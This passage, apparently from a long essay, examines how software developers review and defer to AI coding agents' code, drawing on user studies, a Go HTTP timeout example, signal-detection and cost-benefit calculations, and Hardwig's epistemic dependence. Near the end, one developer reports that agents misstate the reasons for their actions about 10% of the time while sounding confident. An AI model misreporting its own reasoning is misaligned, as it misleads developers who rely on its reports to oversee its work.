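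When something went wrong, some participants suspected themselves or their computers before they suspected the AI. One said "ChatGPT is always right" and blamed wrong output on a badly written prompt. Another had a problem with generated code and spent three minutes checking whether the laptop was broken. In the pasteurization plant experiments, a fault affected operators' trust for several trials. But a developer who blames her own prompt or computer for the agent's fault has no reason to trust the agent less.

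Developers are probably more likely to blame themselves in this way when a library is unfamiliar, because newcomers can't easily tell a wrong function call from a faulty installation. Wu, Li and colleagues didn't test this, and they don't say how many participants blamed themselves. The participant who called ChatGPT always right also reported feeling guilty about finishing the GitHub task without learning anything, so people can evidently feel uncomfortable about relying on AI and still trust it.

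### What experienced developers did outside their field

*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict these accounts. Between August and October 2025, the researchers observed 13 developers working with agents on tasks of their own choice and surveyed 99 others, all with at least three years of professional experience. They concluded that such developers plan the work, give detailed instructions and supervise the agent instead of "vibe coding", which means trusting the AI without carefully reviewing what it writes. Survey respondents reported having to change the agent's code about half the time.

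In the observed sessions, however, the form of supervision depended on whether the developer knew the field. Nine developers worked within their expertise, and all nine carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Of the four who worked outside it, none reviewed an agent's changes to the code. Three let the agent write the code:

- One was building a login system. He or she reviewed the agent's plan, which ran to about 70 steps, had the agent carry out no more than six at a time, and tried out the result.
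- One was improving a tutorial for a dashboard, and checked it by using the interface. Like the developer of the login system, this participant refused to let the agent install some of the packages it proposed.
- One was fixing the interface of an object-detection program, and used a debugger (a tool for pausing a program and inspecting its data) to track down misbehaving code from the agent.

The fourth, who was reworking an unfamiliar chatbot, wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain how the program fitted together.

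The three who delegated the coding deferred to the agent on how to write it, but kept control of the requirements, the packages and the visible results. Huang and colleagues count this as control, but Dhanorkar and colleagues might have called part of it trust by necessity, so the two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Developers can also supervise an agent closely without approving each step. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often.

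Unfamiliarity probably contributed to the three not reading the code, although three people are very few and they chose their own tasks. Lower stakes could also explain it, since none of the three was working on production software and five of the nine experts were. But the other four experts were doing exploratory research or working on projects outside their jobs, and they still reviewed every change. "Unfamiliar" here meant outside the developer's professional field, which needn't involve a new language. The paper is inconsistent about one of the nine experts, whom it elsewhere lists as working outside their field. If that listing is correct, that expert reviewed every change on an unfamiliar task.

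The survey shows that developers may defer on a library's details by choice. One respondent was glad never to have to care again about the best way to do some small thing in a particular framework, because the agent reads the latest documentation and follows it. Respondents were less willing to let an agent choose the library. Of the five who mentioned choosing technologies, frameworks or libraries, four considered agents unsuitable for it. The researchers recruited through AI-related projects on GitHub, and only about 6% of those they contacted responded, so these views come from people with an active interest in AI.

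### Counting biased actions

Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tried to measure how often developers' decisions are biased. They watched seven students and seven professionals think aloud while working on their own projects for an hour each, and divided the sessions into 2,013 actions, such as editing a file, running a program or pasting in a suggestion. They classed 983 of these, or 48.8%, as biased. The share was 56.4% for the 808 actions that involved a language model and about 44% for the rest.

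These figures depend on how the researchers defined bias. They started with 239 biases and worked with a cognitive psychologist to narrow them to 90, in 15 categories. Two researchers then examined each action along with what the participant had said, and discussed the categories until they agreed. An action counted as biased if it fitted at least one category. This method doesn't establish what the participant would have done without the bias, or whether the resulting code was wrong.

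Some of the categories are also very broad. One covers treating an AI as if it were human, which includes saying "please" and "thank you" to a chatbot. Participants later undid about 30% of the biased actions that involved a language model and about 29% of the unbiased ones. The label evidently didn't identify decisions that participants soon regretted, though it may have identified mistakes they never noticed.

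An earlier study found a similar rate of bias among programmers who worked without language models. It used ten categories of bias and classed 45.7% of actions as biased. When Zhou and colleagues applied the same categories to their own data, they got 47.1%.

The category closest to automation bias is "suggester preference", which means preferring suggestions from a more systematic or automated source without evidence that they are better. It covered 102 actions, or 12.6% of those involving a language model, and ten of the 14 participants showed it. One experienced Python programmer was building a web dashboard and didn't want to deal with HTML. He asked ChatGPT for a solution entirely in Python and pasted it in without review. When it failed, he did the same with another AI tool until he had a version that ran without errors, which took seven minutes.

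He deferred to the AI but also avoided the other language, and such avoidance was common. Another category, "familiarity preference", covered 89 actions in which participants favoured tools and approaches they already knew. Unfamiliarity can therefore lead developers to steer an AI towards what they know, where they may be better able to judge its output. Zhou and colleagues didn't record how well participants knew the language or library involved in each action, so we can't tell from their data whether deference or avoidance is more common when developers are on unfamiliar material. Participants also mostly used chatbots, so the 12.6% isn't a rate for coding agents.

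### Who reads the code

If developers also skip reading generated code in languages they know, then skipping it in an unfamiliar language isn't evidence of trust by necessity. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that many do. It surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh, mostly software engineers, about AI-assisted programming in general. 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it, 45% said they read the code but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30% said they skimmed it or ran it straight away.

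The share of respondents who said they read every line jumped from about 11% among those with up to seven years of programming experience to 51% among those with eight or more. All nine experts in the study by Huang and colleagues, including two with only three years of professional experience, reviewed every change. However, they knew that researchers were watching, and reviewing every change is less demanding than thoroughly reading every line.

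Respondents who said they read carefully were much less likely to say they accepted code because it "looks right" (a correlation of −0.68) or that they looked less closely at answers the AI presented confidently (−0.62). Both measures in each correlation are self-reported, so a general wish to appear careful could account for part of the relationship. One respondent admitted to merging a change after only skimming it because the model had explained it so confidently, with a tidy list of the unusual cases it supposedly handled.

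Latif and colleagues also observed 14 developers building a small web application with their own tools, in languages and frameworks they had chosen. Three read every generated file before running anything. Two others checked the application almost entirely through its interface and didn't read the code. Midway through, the researchers asked each developer to explain, fix or change part of the application. Those who had written the critical code themselves went straight to the right file, but three developers, including the two who had relied on the interface, couldn't find it.

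Two more developers had typed hardly any code but found their way around just as quickly. Their teams had given the agent standing instructions to use structures they already knew. Such conventions could also help a developer navigate a program in a new language, but she couldn't use them to check whether an unfamiliar library function does what the agent claims.

Several of the 14 participants decided what to delegate based on how confident they were in each area. One, who specialized in backends (the parts of an application that store and process data), wrote his Go backend by hand and let the AI shape the interface, as Lee and Moray's rule about trust and self-confidence predicts. But he still checked the code the AI wrote, and was one of the three who read every generated file.

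Developers can also accept code they don't trust. One participant kept output he had doubts about because he paid for the AI by use and discarding the output would have wasted that money. He planned to fix any bugs later.

### How often developers defer

Developers use agents to work beyond their expertise, though there are few good figures on how often. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and interviewed 53 staff. According to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*, participants reported succeeding at various technical tasks outside their usual field. One backend engineer, for example, had built a complex interface that they couldn't have built without Claude. A senior engineer, however, mainly used AI where the right answer was already clear.

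Engineers at Anthropic estimated that they could fully delegate up to 20% of their work. They mainly delegated tedious tasks, which a developer can often check easily, so the figure doesn't measure how often developers defer to agents in unfamiliar code. The engineers also work for the company that makes the agent, and the figures are their own estimates. For example, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked them to recall, in bands of 20 percentage points, how much of their work had involved AI a year earlier.

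Records of what people did with an agent don't depend on their memory. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Choices about how to use a library are generally of the second kind, so the agent probably makes most of them whether or not the developer knows the library. Sessions succeeded more often when the person had more expertise in the subject. But Anthropic accepted passing tests or committed code (code saved to the project's history) as evidence of success, so a session could count as successful even if the developer had approved a defect that caused no visible error in a language she couldn't judge.

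*Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) uses public GitHub repositories to study how often Claude Code users take up new languages. It counts a language as unfamiliar if it doesn't appear in the developer's earlier public contributions, so someone who has used Go for years at work could count as a newcomer to it. The paper's economic model assumes that checking the agent's work is no harder in a familiar language than in an unfamiliar one, and usually easier. That assumption is reasonable, but finished contributions can't show how much checking developers did.

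None of these studies measured how often developers accept unfamiliar code on an agent's authority. The closest direct observation comes from the study by Huang and colleagues, in which three developers let an agent write code outside their field and didn't review the changes. The accounts of trust by necessity, the pattern of acceptance at both extremes of familiarity, and the survey figures on who reads every line are all self-reported. Developers may overstate how carefully they review code, since careful review is part of the job. Even an accurate answer can fail to reveal deference, as the Go developer's would if a survey asked whether he had read every line.

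## Why reviewing unfamiliar code misses defects

The developer who shipped a feature in Go a month after starting the language had read every line of the code. But reading gets a defect fixed only if the reviewer also suspects a specific failure, produces evidence that would show it, interprets that evidence correctly and repairs the whole fault. A developer who knows the library may do all of this in seconds. Someone new to it can go wrong at any step and still feel that the review was complete.

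### A download that may never finish

Suppose an agent writes a Go program that fetches exchange rates every hour from another company's server. The request is a single line, `resp, err := http.Get(url)`. The next lines check `err`, which shows whether the request failed, and then read the rates. A newcomer who knows that Go code has to check its errors can see that this code does. The tests pass, using sample rates from a server on the developer's machine that answers immediately.

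`http.Get` sends the request through Go's default client. That client's overall time limit is zero, which means no limit, according to Go's documentation. The default settings allow 30 seconds for connecting and 10 seconds for setting up encryption, but they don't limit the wait for a reply. If the other company's server accepts the connection and then sends nothing, the program can wait indefinitely without crashing or reporting an error.

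Go's default HTTP client still has no time limit, although Go's maintainers have known about the problem for years. A programmer posting as knightXun (2017), in *net/http*, reported to them that a client without a limit gets stuck. One reply objected that if a limit of zero came to mean some standard limit, many programs would break because they would have no way to switch it off.

A reviewer has to notice a missing setting to suspect this defect. Every line shown is correct, and a reviewer who asks a general question such as "what if the network fails?" will find the error check in place. A developer who has had the same trouble with Python's Requests library might think of it, but one who has only read about Go's syntax probably won't.

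A reviewer who suspects a missing timeout needs a test server that accepts a connection and then sends no response. Running the program again with the usual server won't reveal the defect. Disconnecting the computer from the network usually produces an ordinary error, which makes the program look more robust than it is.

She could also misread the result. If the program hangs during her test, she may blame the test server or her own machine, as one participant in the study by Wu, Li and colleagues blamed the laptop. If she has the server reply with an error code, `http.Get` will report no error. According to Go's documentation, the function reports failures to communicate and leaves the program to check the reply's status code. A newcomer could take the absence of an error as proof that the program handled the error code correctly, when it may have accepted an error page in place of the rates.

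The repair can fail too. Suppose she asks the agent for a time limit and it sets `ResponseHeaderTimeout`. This limits only the wait for the headers, the opening lines that describe a reply, so a server that sends the headers and then stalls can still hang the program. The defect would seem fixed, because the silent test server now produces an error after a few seconds. The client's `Timeout` covers the whole exchange, including reading the data, but it also cuts off a healthy download that takes too long. Choosing between the two settings requires knowledge of the library that she lacks.

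### Where reviews of an agent's code broke down

The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues shows how often people complete these steps. Its 36 participants, aged 19 to 35, worked on six short Python tasks, such as adding up a member's charges or merging overlapping class times. For each task, they had a coding agent write a function. They could then read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs or question the agent. The code had to pass hidden checks before they could hand it over, and participants were told that these checks covered only basic functionality.

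The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a silent defect in two, and failed the checks in two, with a comment that pointed out the problem. Participants saw each condition once in the first three tasks and once in the last three, and between the two sets they learned how their first three solutions had done. They resolved 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. The table shows how far each review got.

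| How the review ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| The participant made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| The participant tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| The participant produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but didn't repair it | 4 |
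| The participant resolved the defect | 28 |

In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. Most of the failures came from checking the wrong thing rather than failing to check, since 65 of the 71 reviews included at least one check beyond the required ones.

In the charges task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example, asking the agent to "check" its code, or testing a cancelled charge might not expose this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero, but a participant had to think of refunds before running that test.

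The counts at the intermediate steps are approximate because they rely on one researcher's classification of participants' messages and test code. A second researcher independently classified about a quarter of the material and agreed with the first 75% of the time. The overall success rate also depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Nine of 12 participants resolved the refund defect, but only one resolved a defect in which the code used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than" and therefore merged back-to-back classes.

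In all of these tasks, the written brief stated the requirements, so participants could reread it to learn which defects to look for. A request for hourly exchange rates wouldn't normally mention time limits. Someone reviewing code that uses an unfamiliar library should therefore find it harder to know what to look for than these participants did. The experiment can't confirm this, because its participants differed in Python skill and the researchers didn't vary how familiar a library was.

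Developers who know about a risk don't always think of it at the right time. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional software engineers about security and then observed them writing security-related code with an AI agent. None of those observed put a security requirement in their first request, including people who had just described the relevant vulnerability in the interview. Engineers who started their careers before AI tools became common didn't reliably do better than those who had always had them. The sample is small, but it shows that developers can know about a risk and still not address it in their code, even within a single session.

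### Skill, confidence and the memory of a failure

In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants who rated themselves beginners in Python resolved 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediates 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, with two silent defects each, so the beginner and advanced figures each rest on about a dozen tasks. Experience in delegating work to AI agents had no detectable link with success.

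Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their results. In 79% of the tasks where they failed to resolve a silent defect, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Less skilled participants missed more defects but were not correspondingly less confident. Average confidence on these tasks fell only from 4.17 to 4.09 after the first round, even though participants had by then seen some of their solutions fail.

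They resolved 18 of 35 silent defects in the second round, however, up from 10 of 36 in the first. They were no more likely to make additional checks, but more of their checks addressed the requirements, and they more often recognised what the results meant. One participant said that failing a task they had thought was fine made a "trap" seem likely. At work, developers rarely learn so promptly about defects they have approved.

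Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were a better guide than their confidence to whether they had resolved a silent defect. The ratings averaged 4.14 out of 5 when they had and 3.49 when they hadn't. Sixteen people resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and ten of them rated themselves as more thorough on the one they resolved. The ratings were useful mainly for comparing reviews by the same person, since people who generally gave high ratings didn't check more than others. Successful reviews also took longer, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 for unsuccessful ones. Part of that gap is probably time spent repairing a defect after finding it, so it doesn't show that the unsuccessful reviews would have succeeded with five more minutes.

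A recent failure may also help. When a silent defect came straight after a task with a visible failure, participants resolved 12 of 24. When a task with correct code came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. This would fit the older finding that people watch automation less closely while it works well, but the evidence is weak. The 11 tasks came from only six people, and the tasks differed greatly in difficulty, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. The two counts also total one fewer success than the paper's overall percentages imply, and one more success would double the rate in the smaller group. Across all tasks, participants resolved silent defects at about the same rate before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%).

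### What an approval is worth

Whether a review is useful depends on how the reviewer treats sound code as well as faulty code. Someone who rejects everything catches every defect and is no help. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgements of this kind, therefore works with two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of faulty changes that the reviewer rejects. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound changes that she also rejects. Her sensitivity, or ability to tell the two apart, is

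d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A reviewer who rejects faulty and sound changes equally often has a d′ of zero, whether she rejects 5% of them or 95%.

In an invented example, an agent produces 1,000 changes, of which 100 are faulty. An expert catches 80% of the faulty changes and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones. A newcomer to the library catches 30% and wrongly rejects 20%. The last column shows the same newcomer after someone tells her to be much stricter.

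| | Expert | Newcomer | Stricter newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate H | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| False-alarm rate F | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 2.12 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Faulty changes approved | 20 | 70 | 20 |
| Sound changes approved | 810 | 720 | 270 |
| Faulty share of approved changes | 2.4% | 8.9% | 6.9% |

Without review, 10% of the changes would be faulty. The expert's review cuts this to 2.4%, so her approval is good evidence that a change is sound. The newcomer's review cuts it only to 8.9%, so her approval is very weak evidence. Her rejections are also weak evidence of a defect, since only 30 of the 210 changes she rejects are faulty.

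If she becomes stricter without learning anything about the library, her sensitivity stays the same. She now catches as many faulty changes as the expert, but she also rejects 630 of the 900 sound ones, and 6.9% of what she approves is still faulty. To do better she has to raise d′, for instance by looking up how each function behaves, which takes time she may not be able to justify.

The agent's 10% fault rate in this example affects the quality of approved changes as much as the reviewer does. If the agent made a fault in only one change in 100, about 99% of even the newcomer's approved changes would be sound, but almost entirely because the agent made so few faults. A team could easily credit its review process for the agent's reliability.

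### How well programmers judge code they can read

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, measured both rates among 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. Participants read short functions with assertions written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a condition is true, in this case a condition on a function's result, and raises an error if it isn't. Half of the assertions were wrong.

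Participants recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. Their hit rate was therefore 0.49 and their false-alarm rate 0.26, which gives a d′ of roughly 0.6, much closer to the invented newcomer's than to the expert's. If one assertion in ten were wrong and people judged at the same rates, 7.1% of the assertions they accepted would be wrong. This is only an illustration, because people might judge differently when errors are that rare.

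One function in the experiment returned the elements that two lists have in common, without duplicates. The incorrect assertion for it kept repeated elements from the first list, so it would raise an error on some correct results. 10% of the participants who saw this assertion recognised that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw a correct assertion for the same function recognised that it was right.

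Participants' confidence averaged about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, regardless of whether the assertion was right or whether they judged it correctly. They took an average of 123 seconds to catch an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds to accept one. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that programmers may be inclined to accept what an AI has written, or that finding an error may be harder than confirming that a statement is right. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because no participants judged the same assertions believing that a person had written them.

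Ten other programmers judged five assertions each while thinking aloud. In 18 of the 29 cases where they concluded that an assertion was wrong, they worked through an example on which it would fail. In 14 of those 18, they had already judged the assertion wrong by other means and used the counterexample, the most convincing evidence against an assertion, to confirm it. This fits the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, where most participants who missed a defect never tried an input that would expose it.

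The two studies have conflicting findings on skill. Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that programming experience, Python expertise or practice with assertions predicted accuracy. Their participants were given all the information they needed (a short function, a description of what it should do and the assertion), so the task mostly tested careful logic. Most of them also knew Python at least moderately well, which would make any effect of skill harder to see. Dissanayake and colleagues included beginners and asked people to find and fix faults in longer code, but they had far fewer participants. Neither study tested knowledge of a library's behaviour, where expertise probably matters most because that behaviour can't be worked out from the code on the screen.

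Outside the laboratory, people's confidence in their checks seems to have little to do with how they check. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 506 accounts in which scientists and other researchers described a recent time they had used AI for programming. Just over half mentioned running the code, 19% mentioned reading it, and only 9% mentioned consulting documentation or another reference, the kind of check that would reveal Go's missing time limit. The method people described was not reliably linked to their confidence in their own evaluation. That confidence tended to be higher among people who were more confident in the tool and in their ability to do the task alone.

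Less experienced programmers in this survey also trusted the tool more than themselves, while experienced programmers trusted themselves more, yet both groups checked in much the same ways. Respondents gave only short recollections of a single task, so they may have left out some of their checks.

### Security mistakes with and without AI

Concern that AI makes programmers overconfident goes back to an experiment reported in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022). In it, 47 people, most of them students, worked on five security-related tasks in Python, JavaScript and C, and 33 of them could use an early assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model. Those 33 wrote less secure code than the others on four of the five tasks, but on all five they rated their code as more secure, on average, than the others rated theirs.

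Some of the mistakes involved languages and libraries that participants didn't know. One participant, who said they were very weak in JavaScript, "trusted the machine to know more than I did." Another received Python code for signing messages, but it wouldn't run because it didn't load a required library. The participant identified the missing library from the error messages, wrote some tests and submitted the code once it passed. The code worked but was insecure. The most common fault in that task was an unsafe source of random numbers, which came from the choice of library. The assistant often chose libraries whose own documentation describes them as insecure.

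The effect on security was less certain than the paper's summary implies. When Perry and colleagues combined all five tasks and allowed for participants' backgrounds, the difference between the groups fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). In other experiments, Sandoval and colleagues found at most a 10% increase in critical security bugs, and Asare and colleagues found that GitHub Copilot improved security only on more complex problems.

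*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reviews those experiments and reports a newer one with 44 professional developers. Each developer did one Java task with Copilot and another without AI. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server, and the other was to use Google's authorization system to count the unread messages in a Gmail account. The developers knew that the researchers would assess the code's security as well as its function.

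Copilot helped developers produce working code. In the Gmail task, 91% of developers with Copilot succeeded, compared with 45% of those without it. But none of the analysed solutions was fully secure, and Copilot made no significant difference to security or to how secure developers thought their code was. Across the 88 tasks, developers disagreed only 11 times with the statement that they had solved the task securely. Copilot ran on GPT-4o, a much weaker model than current agents use, so the results are better evidence about developers than about the code that agents write today.

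In the connection task, none of the 44 developers included a check that the name on the server's certificate (its proof of identity) matched the server they meant to reach. Like the missing time limit in Go, this omission leaves no faulty line to notice, and the program works in ordinary use. Half of the developers had Copilot and half had no AI, so deference to a machine can't be the whole explanation.

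## When it is reasonable to accept code one cannot judge

A newcomer to Go who approves an agent's change without being able to judge it has deferred to the agent. This was reasonable if checking the change would have taken more effort than it was worth, given how much the check would have caught and how much harm a defect could do. She showed automation bias if she skipped an easy and useful check because an agent had written the code. Neither conclusion depends on whether the code later turns out to be faulty.

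### What a check is worth

On average, a check pays when

q × H × L > c

Here q is the chance that the change contains a silent defect, H is the share of such defects that the check catches, L is the loss if one ships, and c is the effort of checking. The left-hand side is the average loss that the check prevents. Measuring L and c in hours of work makes them easy to compare.

In an invented example, q is 0.05 and L is 40 hours, the time it takes to trace the fault, repair it and correct the records it damaged. Accepting a change unchecked then leads to an average loss of 2 hours. An expert who catches 80% of defects in half an hour prevents 1.6 hours of that loss, so her check is worthwhile. A newcomer who spends two hours and catches 30% saves only 0.6 hours, less time than she spent checking. If she asks an expert instead and this takes 1.5 hours of their combined time, it saves 1.6 hours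 and is just worthwhile.

The table shows the average total cost of each option in hours, counting both the check and the defects it misses.

| | L = 40 hours | L = 400 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks | 2.0 | 20.0 |
| The newcomer checks | 3.4 | 16.0 |
| The newcomer asks an expert | 1.9 | 5.5 |
| An expert checks a change she requested herself | 0.9 | 4.5 |

When L is 400 hours, the expert's check saves a net 15.5 hours and the newcomer's saves 4. The newcomer's check saves more time than it takes once L passes about 133 hours. Even then it misses most defects, and at 400 hours the missed defects still cause an average loss of 14 hours. A check can therefore be worth doing even if it doesn't make the code safe to accept.

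Some developers seem to reason this way about L. In the interviews for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, one developer described sometimes reviewing an agent's additions to an existing system more strictly than a colleague's. Participants admitted to scrutinizing prototypes less, and one was content with "letting the agent just run wild" on a demo. This variation helps to separate reasonable deference from bias, because a developer who weighs the stakes will accept code less readily as they rise, while one who approves payment code as casually as a demo probably isn't weighing them.

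The rule also explains why ignoring a visible warning is hard to defend. The warning takes a minute to read and is a sign that a defect is more likely. A developer who accepts code that disables an identity check, with the warning on her screen, can't claim that looking into it would have taken too much effort.

The rule leaves out false alarms. Suppose the expert wrongly rejects 10% of sound changes, and each wrong rejection causes an hour of needless work. That adds almost six minutes to the average time that asking her takes, which cancels nearly all of the six-minute gain in the 40-hour case. The rule also gives all defects the same weight, although a newcomer may mostly catch the minor ones. Finally, the rule is based on averages, so a company that a single failure could ruin should check more than the rule implies.

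Another omission is what the newcomer learns. Two hours with Go's documentation may make her next check faster and better, so a check that isn't worth the time for one change may be worth it for someone who expects to approve fifty. Losses can also build up over many changes, which matters most when an agent writes a whole project. Much of L may fall on users or colleagues, so a developer who counts only her own hours will check too little.

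### Optimal checking and the charge of complacency

Calling someone complacent implies that they should have checked more. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how people supervise automation, argued in 2000 that a missed fault doesn't show that they should have. Someone who watches several instruments can look at only one at a time, so even if she divides her attention optimally, she will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a fault appears. To show complacency, researchers have to show that she checked the instruments less often than was optimal.

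Moray and Inagaki also objected to the blame that the word carries. In a passage quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, they wrote that such behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design." An agent that returns a 2,000-line change with a one-line summary makes adequate review laborious, and the developer who then skims the change didn't cause that.

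Their standard is difficult to apply because somebody has to work out the optimal rate. SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site, notes that this is very hard to do rigorously for people who supervise a system. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes an attempt to do so for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention and finds the one with the lowest penalty.

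When the researchers applied the model to data from an earlier experiment, participants with constantly reliable automation monitored less efficiently, as complacency would predict. But they became more efficient over time, whereas a complacent person should check less and less as the automation keeps working. In this model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. That result doesn't carry over to code review under the cost rule, where a lower q makes each check less valuable.

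A developer's missed defect is equally hard to interpret. If it is sensible for her to check one change in five, she will miss about 80% of the defects even if her checks are perfect, and none of those misses shows that she should have checked more. If every change had the same known q, H, L and c, following the rule would mean checking all of them or none. Spot checks make sense because changes differ and because she can use them to learn what q is.

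In a 2012 conference paper discussed in the Aerossurance article, Gemma Innes-Jones suggested dropping the label and asking how people perceive and tolerate risk. Some people don't notice a risk, while others notice it and judge it small enough to accept. A developer who doesn't know that Go's HTTP client lacks a time limit needs information, but one who knows and approves the code anyway has made a decision that others can dispute.

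People often judge a risk from very few cases. Aerossurance describes a near miss in 2015 near Doncaster, England, where a team of track workers had walked back from their site once while trains were running. Nothing had happened, so they assumed they could do it again after lunch. One uneventful walk is very weak evidence about a rare danger, and a week of trouble-free changes is not much better evidence about q.

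### Measuring whether reliance is appropriate

Most experiments score appropriate reliance from the advice and the final answer alone. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares that approach with two that also record the person's answer before seeing the advice. One, by Schemmer and colleagues, measures how often people with a wrong first answer switch to the AI's correct one, and how often people with a right first answer keep it when the AI is wrong. The other, known as technology dominance, classifies that first switch as "beneficial over-reliance". A developer who replaces a wrong answer with an agent's correct one could thus be relying appropriately or too much, depending on the measure.

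*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) objects to judging reliance by whether each answer turned out right, which can lead to contradictions. When people with AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to rely on the AI too little. Yet most of their mistakes may have come from accepting wrong advice, which looks like relying on it too much.

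Guo and colleagues instead define a person's reliance level as

γ = Pr[a = y_AI | y_AI ≠ y_H]

γ is the probability that a person's final decision, a, matches the AI's recommendation, y_AI, when that differs from the person's own answer, y_H. The benchmark is the γ of an ideally rational person who sees the same information and picks whichever answer is more likely to succeed. A person over-relies on the AI if their γ is above this benchmark and under-relies if it is below.

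A person can have the ideal γ and still decide badly by following the AI in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues therefore separate reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, from discrimination loss, which comes from failing to tell when its answer is better than the person's own.

Suppose a developer and an agent disagree about 100 settings in a library she half knows, and exactly one of them is right each time. The agent is right in 80 cases and the developer in 20. A warning appears in 20 of the cases, and she is right in 15 of those. Her best policy is to follow the agent unless there is a warning. She then follows it in 80% of cases (γ = 80%) and gets 90 settings right. If she follows the agent equally often but picks the cases at random, she gets 68 right on average. She has no reliance loss, because her γ is still 80%, but she has a discrimination loss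 of 22 settings because she ignores the warnings. A colleague who always follows the agent (γ = 100%) over-relies on it but gets 80 right.

Two of the experiments that Guo and colleagues reanalysed show similar patterns. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, people answered law school admission test questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. They followed it somewhat too often, but this did little harm. Most of the loss in their performance came from following it on the wrong questions. In Lai and Tan's experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that consistently outperformed them. They would have done better to follow it every time, because their own opinions added almost nothing useful.

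The framework assumes that people can form an answer of their own. A newcomer who has no idea whether `http.Get` has a time limit has no such answer (y_H), so her reliance level is undefined. If she guesses, she is in much the same position as the people judging hotel reviews, and her best policy is to follow the agent. The agent's answer is better than her guess, but the code may still be too risky to ship.

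Wang and colleagues propose measuring verifiability by the average agreement between a person's verdict on an agent's output and the truth, which doesn't require a first answer. But if agreement means accuracy, people can score higher by not checking. When 5% of changes are faulty, a developer who approves everything is right 95% of the time. A newcomer who rejects 30% of the faulty changes and 20% of the sound ones is right only 77.5% of the time, although her review stops some defects. Which of them does better overall depends on how harmful missed defects and needless rejections are, which accuracy doesn't measure.

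### Deference to experts and to agents

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) argued that a person can rationally believe something without any evidence for it, if she has good reason to believe that someone else has good reasons to believe it. This holds even if she can't carry out the expert's inquiry, assess it or understand it. If such beliefs were irrational, Hardwig pointed out, people's beliefs would become less rational the more their society knew.

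Hardwig went further and argued that thinking for oneself is sometimes irrational. A patient whose doctors disagree still shouldn't read up a little and then diagnose himself. Laypeople can raise objections, but they have to let experts judge those objections. The developer in the example above who overrode the agent at random would have done better to follow this advice.

This kind of deference has limits. Hardwig wrote that "rational deference becomes impossible" if a person has no way of finding out who the experts are. A layperson may also refuse to defer to an expert who is lying, has an interest in the outcome or is covering for colleagues. And a chain of people who rely on one another has to end with someone who has the evidence. Hardwig's example was a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom wouldn't know how a given number had been obtained. They could rely on the number because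 some member of the team had done the work.

Hardwig was writing about people. For his argument to cover a coding agent, a developer would need good reason to think that someone or something had made the relevant inquiry. The inquirer doesn't have to be an expert. Hardwig believed a service station attendant who told him his oil was fine, because the attendant had just checked it. An agent is in a similar position if it has called a library function against a server that doesn't respond and recorded what happened. The developer can see in the log that the test took place, even if she couldn't have thought of it herself.

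An agent can also write the same line of code without looking anything up, because similar lines are common in its training data. Its closing message might be the same either way. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues thought agents gave the wrong reason for their actions about 10% of the time, while sounding very confident. That is one person's impression, but it is a reason to trust the log over the closing message.

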